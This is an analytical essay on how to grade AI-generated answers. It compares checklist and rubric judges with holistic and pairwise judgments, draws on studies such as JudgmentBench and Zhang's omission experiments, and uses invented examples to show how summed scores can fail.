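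Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, proposed a more radical response, in which judges compare pieces of work in pairs and a statistical model turns their judgments into a scale. Whitehouse and Pollitt, in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, report a reliability of 0.97 for 564 essays and 23 judges. The software chose which essays to pair as results came in, which can inflate that figure. High reliability means that the judges' choices fitted a single ranking, not that they noticed anything a mark scheme would have missed.

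There is some evidence that judges who are free to consider anything when comparing essays still give largely the kinds of reasons that a checklist could contain. Whitehouse (2012), in *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays*, studied the notes of judges who had made such comparisons. They mostly used the language of the mark scheme and the official assessment objectives to describe the knowledge in an essay, but did so less when describing skills. Their training may explain this, and a quality that nobody can put into words wouldn't appear in notes anyway.

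### An answer whose steps conflict

Invented examples help show which kinds of failure a better checklist could prevent. Suppose a user has deleted photos from a laptop with a single hard disk and wants them back. The answer explains that deleted files survive until new data overwrites them, and warns the user not to save anything to the disk. It then recommends downloading a recovery program, installing it on the laptop, copying the recovered photos to an external drive, and making regular backups.

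| Item | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Explains that new data can overwrite deleted files | yes |
| Warns the user not to write to the disk | yes |
| Recommends recovery software | yes |
| Advises saving the recovered photos on another drive | yes |
| Recommends regular backups | yes |

The summed score is 1.0, but installing the program writes to the disk and could destroy the photos. The user should have run it from a USB stick. Every verdict in the table is correct, so a more accurate judge would give the same score.

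One obvious fix is to add an item for coherence, such as "Can the user follow all the steps without one undoing another?" This could catch the problem, because a judge that grades one item at a time still reads the whole answer. The judge would have to work out which steps affect each other and know that installing software writes to the disk. The item therefore requires a holistic judgment despite its yes/no format, and there is no reason to expect judges to agree on it as easily as on a narrow question like whether the answer mentions backups.

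The new item's effect on the total also depends on its weight. If all six items have equal weight, the dangerous answer still scores 5/6, or 0.83. A safe answer that leaves out the explanation and the advice on backups scores 4/6, or 0.67. The safe answer would score higher only if the coherence item had more than twice the weight of each other item.

Another fix is to write a checklist item for the specific case, such as "Does not tell the user to install anything on the affected disk." Even a small model could check this reliably, but someone has to foresee the mistake. Five pieces of advice form 10 pairs that might conflict, and twenty form 190, though most pairs never would. Reading some answers before writing the list makes this easier, as Viswanathan and colleagues do, but a better model may make mistakes that those answers didn't contain.

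An item for overall quality, such as "Is this a good answer?", could catch the conflict along with any other fault. Sadler objects that such an item double-counts, since overall quality includes everything else on the list. An answer that leaves out backups would lose a point for the omission and might lose another for being worse overall. Viswanathan and colleagues accepted some double-counting when they added a broad item to every list.

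Developers can avoid double-counting by recording the overall verdict separately from the summed score. If they then read the answers where the two differ, they would see the kind of discrepancy that Sadler's markers removed by adjusting scores.

### Advice the user has already tried

In another invented case, a user has slept badly for four months. They have given up coffee, kept their phone out of the bedroom and gone to bed at the same time every night, but none of it has helped. The answer recommends the same three steps, and seeing a doctor if the problem continues. It would get full marks on a standard checklist for sleep advice, even though the suggestion to see a doctor is the only part that is new to the user.

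A checklist item for internal coherence wouldn't help, because the answer is coherent but doesn't fit the user's message well. A judge that doesn't read the message, like Qin and colleagues' GPT-4 judge, can't detect this problem.

An item written for this case, "Does not offer as new advice anything the user has already tried," works much better than a coherence item. Someone can write it from the user's message without predicting the answer. Many of the checklists in earlier sections are specific to a prompt and could include such an item. The example therefore counts strongly against a standard list for all questions about sleep but only weakly against a list written for this user.

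But the item can also penalise a good answer. Suppose another answer suggests keeping the regular schedule but getting up at a fixed time and going to bed only when sleepy. It repeats something the user tried, but offers a reason it may have failed. A strict judge might fail this answer for repeating old advice, while a lenient judge might pass the original answer because it worded the advice differently. The item's writer can add "unless the answer explains what to do differently", much as a legal reviewer loosened one of DeCE's criteria. People tend to think of such exceptions when they read an answer that needs one, as premise 2 predicts.

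An overall item could ask whether the answer would help this particular user, which would cover both the useless repetition and the useful one without an explicit exception. But the verdict would then depend on how much attention the judge pays to the user's history, and readers can't tell how much from a single yes or no.

### Zhang's experiment on omissions

Premise 3 is that working through a list draws attention away from whatever the list leaves out. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) offers a way to test this. Judges read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, then labelled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. An answer that was correct but omitted part of the reference counted as partially supported.

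Zhang compared four prompts. One told the judge to split the candidate answer into claims and check each against the reference. Another told it to split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covered them, and a third did both. The fourth, a holistic prompt, told the judge to consider correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without splitting either text. Each judge gave its label in one call, and no formula calculated the label from the checks.

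The test used three sets of questions, with 400 candidate answers for each. Half of the candidates were exact copies of the reference answer. For ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and need answers that cover several interpretations, the other candidates included only half of the short answers. For QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers, they listed only half of them. For TruthfulQA, they were wrong answers, typically common misconceptions.

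| Judge | ASQA: split answer | ASQA: holistic | ASQA: split reference | ASQA: split both | TruthfulQA: split answer | TruthfulQA: holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | – | – | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 | 96.3 | 93.0 |

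(Percentage of labels correct. Zhang ran Sonnet with two of the prompts only.)

On ASQA, splitting the answer did worse than the holistic prompt by 7.25 to 15.5 points, while splitting the reference did better by 12.5 to 21.3 points. Splitting the answer can miss omissions, as it did on a question about the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference says that construction started on 28 July 1923, but that work on the arch didn't begin until 26 October 1928. The candidate gives only the 1923 date. When Opus split the answer, it found one true claim and labelled the answer supported. It noticed the missing date both with the holistic prompt and when it split the reference.

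The failure was severe for the weaker judges. GPT-4.1 marked only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers as incomplete when it split the answer, compared with 46.5% with the holistic prompt and 87% when it split the reference.

The main prompt for the judges that split the answer never mentioned completeness, which might explain their errors. Zhang therefore used 50 of the ASQA answers to test a version that explicitly asked for completeness. Opus still got 78% right, compared with 88 to 94% for three versions of the holistic prompt.

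Another check tests premise 3 even more directly. Zhang gave judges the holistic instructions but had them fill in the fields from the split-answer prompt: claims, supported claims and unsupported claims, with no field for what was missing. On the same 50 answers, Opus's accuracy fell from 88% to 80% and GPT-4.1's from 72% to 62%, close to the 78% and 58% they got when they split the answer. The fields alone seem to have directed the judges' attention, although each drop amounts to only four or five answers.

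Extra checks can also make a judge perform worse. On ASQA, every judge that split both texts into claims did worse than when it split only the reference, even though it had the same reference claims to check. This is a reason to be cautious about adding items to a checklist, at least when the judge handles them all in one call.

On omissions, the split reference won by a wide margin. It is the design closest to a checklist, so these results are not evidence for holistic judges over checklists. Like a checklist of required points, a split reference lists what an answer should contain, and the judge then looks for it. The DeCE judge calculates recall in the same way. On QAMPARI, splitting the reference used 63 to 69% more tokens but did no better than the holistic prompt, which was already right more than 99% of the time.

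On TruthfulQA, by contrast, splitting the answer into claims was slightly more accurate than the holistic prompt for all four judges, and the difference was statistically significant for two of them. The wrong answers in this dataset contradict the reference, and Zhang hypothesizes that checking claims one by one makes a contradiction harder to overlook.

The ranking of methods on ASQA also depends on a strict definition of completeness. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand, 20 from each set, and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all of them incomplete ASQA answers. One gave 6 December 1865 as the date on which the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment to the US constitution. That answers the question, and Zhang labelled it "supported", but the reference also covered the amendment's passage through Congress. Under these looser labels, splitting the answer came first for every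 judge, with 54 or 55 of the 60 correct, compared with 52 or 53 for the holistic prompt and 50 to 52 for splitting the reference. The differences are tiny, and the labels come from one person, who may have seen the judges' verdicts. Still, a judge that looks for omissions will do badly if the omitted material wasn't needed.

None of this tests coherence. The incomplete answers are shortened lists, and the misconceptions contradict the reference, not themselves. No candidate answer includes every required point but arranges them in a way that makes the answer bad. A judge that split the reference into separate points could still give full marks to the advice about deleted photos, because it includes each required step. Testing coherence would require pairs of answers that cover the same points, only one of which contradicts itself.

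### When the list includes creativity

A developer can add a missing quality, such as creativity, to a list. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), a study of Korean school essays, tested a list that already included creativity. Three people studying Korean language and literature graded six student essays and 24 essays by four AI models on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The AI essays scored 18.35 points higher than the student essays.

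| Criterion (maximum points) | Student essays | AI essays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (100) | 53.44 | 71.79 | +18.35 |
| Spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitable register (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Sufficient evidence (5) | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative wording (10) | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |

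(Average scores for the total and six of the 16 criteria. Park and Han calculated the differences before rounding.)

Spelling and register account for 45% of the gap. The student essays averaged higher than those of any of the four models on creative content and natural phrasing, and tied with the best model's essays on creative wording. The rubric did record these qualities, but high marks for spelling obscured them in the total.

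Changing the weights wouldn't easily reverse the result. Without the three criteria on which students led or tied, the AI essays are ahead by about 23.3 points. Those three criteria would have to count nearly five times as much for the student essays to catch up. The AI essays also scored higher on evidence and organisation, so their lead doesn't come only from surface polish. The comparison covers criteria and totals, so it doesn't show which essays the readers would have preferred as a whole.

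The evidence for the students' advantage is weak as well. The three readers agreed well on the total score, with an intraclass correlation of 0.82 for their average (1 would mean perfect agreement). For the three criteria in question, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.41, and none of the values was clearly above zero. On natural phrasing, one reader rated every model above the students and another rated the students above every model. The scale may have increased the disagreement, since the only printed options for creative content were 0 and 10.

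The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from AI models, and they guessed each essay's source while grading it. They may have been more willing to call an essay creative if they suspected that a student had written it.

Graders agreed little on these three criteria, so a filter that makes a checklist more reliable by dropping the items on which graders disagree, like the one Chen and colleagues use for AI judges, would probably remove them early. The AI essays' lead would then grow from 18.4 points out of 100 to about 23.3 out of 75. The remaining scores would be more consistent, but the checklist would no longer include the only criteria on which the students clearly did better.

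A study of lesson plans found a milder conflict between scores and comments. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, had 20 teachers grade plans from three AI systems on four criteria worth 11 points in total. The average totals were 10.05, 9.55 and 9.05, and most of the differences were not significant. In their written comments, the teachers were most enthusiastic about the system with the highest average and praised its creativity, realistic settings and ready-made worksheets. An AI judge gave every plan full marks on two of the four criteria, so those items couldn't distinguish between the systems.

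Wang, Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard rubrics may not capture what teachers value. But the scores and the comments favoured the same system, and the paper reports themes in the comments instead of counting how many teachers preferred each system. Agreement among the teachers' scores was also slightly below chance. Low agreement is partly expected when nearly every plan scores close to the maximum, but it makes the scores poor evidence for or against that conclusion.

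### Do holistic judges respond to the whole?

A holistic judge may also miss what a checklist misses. It could give the answer about deleted photos top marks for its clear steps and helpful tone. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, seven judges mostly kept their verdicts after edits that should have changed them, so missing one dangerous phrase would not be unusual.

Human graders have similar problems, and Sadler lists several in his defence of holistic marking. A medium-quality essay gets a lower mark after a run of excellent ones, and knowing that a student is diligent can affect the grade. Markers' standards also drift as they work through a large pile. He sees little reason to think that judgments on single criteria are free of these effects.

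AI judges may also rely on how familiar a text sounds. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, compared prompted judges with a measure that involves no judging at all. Perplexity is low when a model finds each word of a text easy to predict from the words before it:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ words or word fragments, and in this study the model's input also included the task. On writing-quality criteria such as fluency, perplexity correlated at 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores. A model can therefore come fairly close to people's ratings of a text without assessing whether its parts fit together. A similar correlation between a holistic judge's coherence scores and human scores doesn't by itself show that the judge followed the argument.

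This doesn't prove that prompted judges only reward predictable text. On Topical-Chat, perplexity correlated with human ratings at only 0.19, while prompted judges reached about 0.42, so the judges must have used something besides predictability. The models are also old, and the strongest was GPT-4 Turbo.

Murugadoss and colleagues also tested whether more detailed instructions help. They gave judges either only a criterion's name or a full description of what each score means. Averaged over the criteria, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people's grades went from 0.468 with names alone to 0.469 with full descriptions. The small Llama 3 model gained more, from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3 Medium got worse. Telling a capable holistic judge to consider coherence and the user's situation may therefore change its grades very little.

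Length is a more familiar possible source of bias, but the KMed-31B and Mahmoud experiments found that checklist judges can reward it too. Zhang added a sentence of filler to candidate answers and counted how often the label changed. On ASQA, the holistic prompt changed the label for 4% of answers with Opus and 10% with GPT-4.1, compared with 2% and 6% when the judges split the answer. These are differences of only one or two answers out of 50, and the wording of the added sentence explicitly identified it as filler. A confident, polished paragraph with no substance would be a harder test.

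A simple calculation shows what the choice between the two judges depends on. Suppose each answer deserves either a pass or a fail, and let $d$ be the share that deserve to fail only because of something missing from the list. The checklist judge passes all of these, while the holistic judge catches a share $c$ of them. On the remaining answers, their error rates are $e_S$ for the checklist judge and $e_H$ for the holistic judge. The holistic judge makes fewer mistakes overall if

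$$d\,c > (1-d)(e_H - e_S)$$

Suppose 5% of answers have such a hidden fault and the holistic judge catches 60% of them. The holistic judge is then more accurate overall only if its error rate on the other answers is less than about 3 percentage points higher than the checklist judge's. If 20% have a hidden fault, that error rate can be up to 15 points higher. These figures are invented, but a developer can estimate $d$ for a real task by having people read a sample of the answers that pass the checklist, without seeing the list, and count how many they would fail.

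## Do rubric scores or pairwise judgments better recover known differences in quality?

A checklist and an overall rating define quality differently, so when they disagree, neither result shows which is right. Researchers can instead produce answers at fixed levels of quality and check which grading method ranks them in the intended order. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with practising lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, the legal benchmark on which Chen and colleagues tested their filter for contested items.

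Yang and colleagues considered other standards and judged them inadequate. Graders may agree with one another because they all respond to the same surface cue. The outcome of a real case is a poor measure of a brief's quality, since a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side. Constructed quality levels avoid both problems, but the researchers know only which instructions they gave the model that wrote the answers. They have to assume that the answers differed in quality as intended.

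### How the experiment worked

The tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection from the legal AI company Harvey, and represent work at large law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause or analysing a deposition. Yang and colleagues used 30 of the 100 tasks, 16 from transactional practice and 14 from litigation. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 items for each task. Some items add points, and others deduct them for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

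Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its prompt listed six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment (a willingness to take positions) and nuance. Each prompt set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 versions for each task at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of varying answer quality and found this one realistic. GPT-5.4 then compared answers from neighbouring levels. It preferred excellent to good in 69 of 100 pairs, and good to intermediate in 67 of 100. With some other methods, such as using models of different sizes, it preferred the higher-level answer up to 90% of the time, but Yang and colleagues wanted a test that wasn't trivially easy. They had therefore screened the levels using holistic pairwise judgment,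 one of the two methods they were about to compare.

The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the rest. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated between the methods and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments.

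| Measure | Pairwise judgments | Rubric scores | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0.758 (0.494 to 1.021) |
| Win rate | 0.669 | 0.542 | 0.127 (0.067 to 0.186) |
| Median time per judgment (minutes) | 1.92 | 4.73 | |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which the answer from the higher level won or scored higher. A tie between rubric scores counts as half a win, and guessing would give 0.5.

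Whether pairwise comparison saves time depends on the number of answers. Three answers need either three scores or three comparisons. Ten answers need ten scores, which take about 47 minutes at the median speed, but comparing all 45 pairs would take about 86 minutes. Evaluators can estimate a ranking from fewer pairs, with some loss of precision.

### Why pooling widens the gap

A single lawyer who compared two answers picked the one from the higher level about two times in three. Such win rates come from the same judgments as the two correlations but are much less dramatic than the correlations, which make it look as if lawyers can order legal work almost perfectly by comparing it and hardly at all with a rubric.

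The difference arises because Yang and colleagues pooled the judgments on each task before calculating the correlation. About 17 lawyers used each method on a typical task. For the rubric, Yang and colleagues averaged the scores at each level. For the pairwise judgments, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level $q$ a strength $\theta_q$ that predicts how often it beats another level $q'$:

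$$\Pr(q \text{ beats } q') = \frac{e^{\theta_q}}{e^{\theta_q}+e^{\theta_{q'}}}$$

Pooling judgments can make a modest individual preference much more reliable. If 17 lawyers each independently prefer the higher level with a probability of 0.669, their majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with 64% if the probability is 0.542. This comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues averaged the rubric scores instead of taking a vote, but the real figures are similar. Pooled pairwise judgments put 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order, and pooled rubric scores put 57% in that order.

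Rank correlation widens that gap further. With three levels, the correct order scores 1, swapping two neighbours scores 0.5, a complete reversal scores −1, and random orders average 0. Getting 57% of the pairs right therefore gives a correlation close to zero.

Adding more lawyers would push the pairwise correlation towards 1 as long as each lawyer did slightly better than chance and their errors were reasonably independent. With the rubric, more lawyers would only give a more precise estimate of the order that the rubric's criteria produce, which may differ from the true order. The correlation is therefore the relevant figure for a benchmark that collects many judgments per task, while the win rate is more relevant when each pair is judged only once.

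The lawyers' agreement with one another was also modest. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. If each had independently favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time, they would have agreed in 55.7% of cases, so the lawyers seem to have shared little beyond a general tendency to favour the higher level. They usually saw different versions of the answers, however, and might have agreed more often about the same texts.

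### Item ties and deductions

To find out why the rubrics did so badly, Yang and colleagues compared the points that answers from different levels received on each positive item. About three quarters of these comparisons were ties. Excellent answers received more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Most comparisons therefore didn't help rank the answers, and the rest favored the better answer only slightly more often than the worse one. Total scores varied widely, so the lawyers weren't giving every answer nearly full marks.

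Deductions might also have cancelled out the points that better answers earned. The table gives the percentage of the 30 tasks on which the higher level had the higher average score.

| Levels compared | Lawyers: full score | Lawyers: no deductions | GPT-5.4: full score | GPT-5.4: no deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and intermediate | 60 | 63 | 50 | 73 |
| Excellent and good | 53 | 53 | 23 | 57 |
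| Excellent and intermediate | 57 | 63 | 37 | 83 |

For the lawyers, removing deductions made no difference to the comparison of excellent and good answers, and it improved the results in the other two rows by a net one or two tasks. For GPT-5.4, it made a large difference. GPT-5.4 gave excellent answers more positive points than intermediate ones (an average of 10.3 versus 9.4), but it also deducted more from them (3.0 versus 1.9), so the excellent answers had a slightly lower total.

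Length probably explains much of this. GPT-5.4 had instructions to count every occurrence of a fault, and excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, so they had more room for faults. Deductions rose by less than length did, which suggests fewer faults per page, but a partner who has to correct every mistake might still care more about the total than the rate. Dropping the deductions isn't a safe fix, because a score with only positive items rewards adding material, as Mahmoud and colleagues found when they trained a model on such lists.

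### The AI graders

All eight AI graders in the study had higher win rates with pairwise judgments than with rubrics. The gap ranged from 0.17 for GPT-5.4 to 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Grader | Pairwise win rate | Rubric win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.820 | 0.533 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
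| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |

(The lawyers and five of the eight AI graders.)

A program that always chose the longer answer would have had a win rate of 0.993 on the pairs that the lawyers compared, so a high win rate does not show that Opus 4.8 judges legal work better than lawyers do. It may reflect legal judgment, a preference for long memos, or sensitivity to some stylistic habit that Opus 4.6 adopts when a prompt asks for excellence.

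With pairwise judgments, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini, ordered the levels more like the lawyers did. Its order had a mean rank correlation of 0.611 with theirs, compared with 0.375 for GPT-5.4. Yang and colleagues also tried to predict each grader's choices from surface features such as word count, sentence length and number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4.

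The AI graders' rubric scores may also understate how well a checklist judge can perform. Each grader filled in the whole rubric in one call, which lowered accuracy in several of the experiments described earlier.

### Reversing the length

To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers and showed them pairs they had already judged, with the excellent answer unchanged and the lower-level answer rewritten by Opus 4.6. The rewrite was longer than the excellent answer by as much as the original had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate answer had about 3,000.

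Over 300 judgments, the win rate of the excellent answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The lawyers now usually preferred the answer that the model had written to a lower standard.

To estimate the share of the original preference associated with length, Yang and colleagues split it into a length component $L$ and a remainder $Q$. They assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered:

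$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Half of the 26.7-point drop gives $L$ = 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for $Q$. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The 95% interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

The second assumption is hard to believe in full. A model that has to triple the length of an answer will add useful analysis, padding or both. Useful analysis would make the lower-level answer better, so the calculation would wrongly attribute a real improvement to length. Padding would make the answer worse, so the calculation would understate the effect of length. Even in the original answers, greater length may be part of what makes legal work good, because covering exceptions and competing interpretations takes space.

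Without the length component, the model gives a win rate of 57.0%, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The experiment shows that the headline result depends heavily on length, but not how much of the advantage over rubrics would remain if both methods were adjusted for length. Yang and colleagues didn't reverse the lengths for the lawyers who used rubrics, and rubric scores may depend on length too. The two figures also come from different sets of answers.

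### Did the rubrics measure what the prompts changed?

A rubric can recover the intended order only if its items measure the qualities that differ between answers. Yang and colleagues examined five of the rubrics, with 84 items in total. They matched 67 items to one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly to completeness. The other 17 mostly concerned formatting, style or penalties for errors. An answer that took firmer positions or handled ambiguity better would often have earned no extra points.

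Completeness was one of the six qualities, though, so the rubric scores should have differed somewhat if the model followed its instructions. By GPT-5.4's count, the excellent answers earned only about 10% more positive points than the intermediate ones, despite being about twice as long. Perhaps the intermediate answers already contained most of the points the rubric authors considered essential. In that case, the nearly equal scores measured coverage correctly, and the rubrics failed only to measure overall quality.

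Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, makes a related objection that answers which get better or worse in every respect at once are unusually easy for a holistic judge to assess. Real answers differ in which legal issues they address, and rubrics are good at detecting those differences. Nagl also points out that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. That is a fair defence of rubrics in general, but it does not help developers who rely on an unvalidated one.

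Yang and colleagues tested part of this objection by having Opus 4.6 write answers that were strong on some of the six qualities and weaker on others. GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs with both methods. Its win rate was 0.58 with pairwise judgments and 0.45 with rubrics, a gap similar to the one between neighbouring levels in the main experiment. So the advantage of pairwise judgments doesn't seem to depend on all six qualities rising and falling together, at least for this AI grader. No lawyers judged these answers.

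Nagl's other objections concern what a preference can be used for. The best of three bad memos still wins its comparisons, so a ranking can't tell a law firm whether any of them is fit to send to a client. It also gives a student no reasons for a grade, which German examination law requires. Nagl accepts that pairwise judging suits leaderboards and objects to bare preferences, not to comparison as such. Comparing each answer with fixed reference answers and giving a reason for each criterion might solve both problems, but he knows of no test of this. (He works on rubric judges himself, and acknowledges that this may bias his reading of the evidence.)

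### Holistic or pairwise?

JudgmentBench compares rubric grading, in which a lawyer grades one answer at a time, item by item, with pairwise judgment, in which the lawyer makes one overall choice between two answers. The methods differ both in whether the judgment is itemized or holistic and in whether it is absolute or relative, so the advantage of pairwise judgment could come from dropping the items, from seeing two answers side by side, or from both.

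Yang and colleagues discuss two possible explanations, that comparing two things is easier than scoring one and that experienced lawyers recognise tacit qualities no rubric lists. Differences in strictness between lawyers can't explain the result, because each lawyer who used a rubric on a task scored all three quality levels, and a uniformly harsh grader would still rank them correctly.

The results by experience fit poorly with the idea that comparison mainly helps lawyers use tacit knowledge acquired over a career, since the most senior lawyers should then have done best. The pairwise win rate was 0.743 for lawyers with four to seven years of experience but 0.557 for those with at least 20, and the advantage over rubrics shrank from 0.187 to 0.050. Perhaps long memos impress senior lawyers less. But the senior group had only seven lawyers, so this is weak evidence.

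An experiment with four cells would separate the two effects:

| | Absolute | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | One overall mark for each answer | One overall choice between two answers (in JudgmentBench) |
| Itemized | Points for each item, then a sum (in JudgmentBench) | For each item, a choice of the answer that meets it better, then a count |

Call the win rates $W_{HA}$, $W_{HP}$, $W_{IA}$ and $W_{IP}$, with H for holistic, I for itemized, A for absolute and P for pairwise. JudgmentBench measures the difference between two opposite corners, which combines two steps:

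$$W_{HP} - W_{IA} = (W_{HP} - W_{HA}) + (W_{HA} - W_{IA})$$

The first step is the gain from comparing and the second is the gain from dropping the items. If lawyers who gave each answer one overall mark had a win rate of 0.65, dropping the items would account for 0.108 of the 0.127 gap and comparing for only 0.019. With a win rate of 0.56, the shares would be nearly reversed. Both win rates are invented, but adding this cell would give the real one. The fourth cell is needed to find out whether comparing helps as much with items as without them.

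Judges in all four cells of the design should also read the same rubric. JudgmentBench's AI graders saw the rubric when they scored answers but not when they compared them. Gunjal and colleagues found that reading a rubric can matter more than giving a verdict on each of its items.

No published study appears to have tested all four cells on the same answers with the same measure of success. The closest evidence in law is *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI grades with professors' grades on four US law exams. According to Nagl's summary, GPT-5's grades for 205 student scripts correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with an open prompt. Neither scoring each element of the rubric separately nor comparing scripts in pairs with the rubric brought any further gain.

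This suggests that pairwise judging has no general advantage once the judge has good guidance. But the correlations were already high, so there was little room for improvement. If the professors graded with their own rubrics, using their grades as the target also favoured rubric grading. Nagl cites other work that found pairwise ranking beat absolute scoring for essays.

In Furuhashi and colleagues' pairwise test, using no checklist was the worst of seven options for six of the eight judges, but it was never the worst in their scoring test. A checklist may therefore help more when a judge compares answers than when it scores them, which would make the missing itemized pairwise condition especially interesting. But the two tests also used different answers, so the format may not explain the difference.

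*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) comes close to a direct comparison. It uses item-by-item judgments in both absolute and pairwise form, with GPT-OSS-120B as the main judge. But it too tests the two forms on different benchmarks, measuring exact agreement on a five-point scale for the absolute form and accuracy of choices for the pairwise form.

The JudgmentBench answers are public, so researchers could fill the two missing cells with AI judges at little cost. They would first need to remove the correlation between length and quality level in those answers, because otherwise a judge that merely preferred longer texts could perform best.

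## What does adding up the items assume?

In the legal experiment, an answer could lose through deductions the points it had earned for better coverage. The formula made that trade, not any single verdict, so a checklist judge can get every item right and still rank two answers in the wrong order. A summed score assumes that:

- success on one item can make up for failure on another
- the weights are right, and right for every answer
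- no two items give credit for the same thing
- meeting an item is worth the same whatever else is true of the answer or the situation

These assumptions may all be nearly true for a request with ten separate formatting rules, but they are less plausible for medical advice. Yet the survey by Chen and colleagues defines a rubric in a way that requires its criteria to be "partitioned into mutually independent units".

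### One vital warning and four minor items

In an invented example, a user who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has hurt their back and asks what to do about the pain. They are thinking of taking ibuprofen.

| Item | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding | no | yes |
| Suggests a heat pack | yes | yes |
| Says how long back pain usually lasts | yes | yes |
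| Encourages gentle movement | yes | no |
| Suggests a comfortable sleeping position | yes | no |

The ranking depends on the rule for combining these verdicts.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4 | 3 | A |
| Weight of 5 on the warning | 4 | 7 | B |
| Warning required | fails | passes | B |
| Pareto dominance | better on two items | better on one item | neither |

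Pareto dominance, which Huynh and colleagues applied to essay traits, can't rank A and B because each meets an item that the other misses. Most people would choose B because they know what internal bleeding is, but that knowledge affects the score only through the scoring rule. If the warning has weight $w$, A gets 4 points and B gets $w + 2$, so B leads only if $w$ is more than 2.

Now suppose someone adds two items, "Advises against long bed rest" and "Recommends short walks". Both nearly repeat the item on gentle movement, and only A meets them. With equal weights, A's lead grows from 4–3 to 6–3, although neither answer has changed. With a weight of 5 on the warning, B still leads by 7 to 6, but a third copy would produce a tie and a fourth would put A ahead. With $k$ copies, B leads only if

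$$w > 2 + k$$

A weight that was large enough for the original list can therefore become too small when the list grows.

### When minor items pay for a vital one

Decision analysts call a rule compensatory if strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. *PEJWAK* (2026), a paper on decisions with several criteria, contrasts the weighted sum with a weighted product and with procedures that allow a veto. If $r_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1, the product is

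$$\prod_k r_k^{\,w_k}$$

With five equally weighted criteria, an answer that scores 0.1 on the warning and 1 on everything else gets 0.82 from the sum and 0.63 from the product. A score of 0 on the warning makes the product 0. The product therefore suits graded scores better than yes/no verdicts, because a single "no", even on the sleeping position, would fail the whole answer.

Developers can let good scores on minor items make up for bad ones and still forbid this for vital items. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential item, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark on building financial spreadsheets, uses a milder method. Finance experts set its weights so that, within a category, one "ultra important" failure outweighs up to five merely important ones.

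When failing a required item sets the whole score to zero, the score depends heavily on one verdict. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of the answers that meet the requirement, 10% of good answers score zero. With three such items and independent errors, that share rises to 27%.

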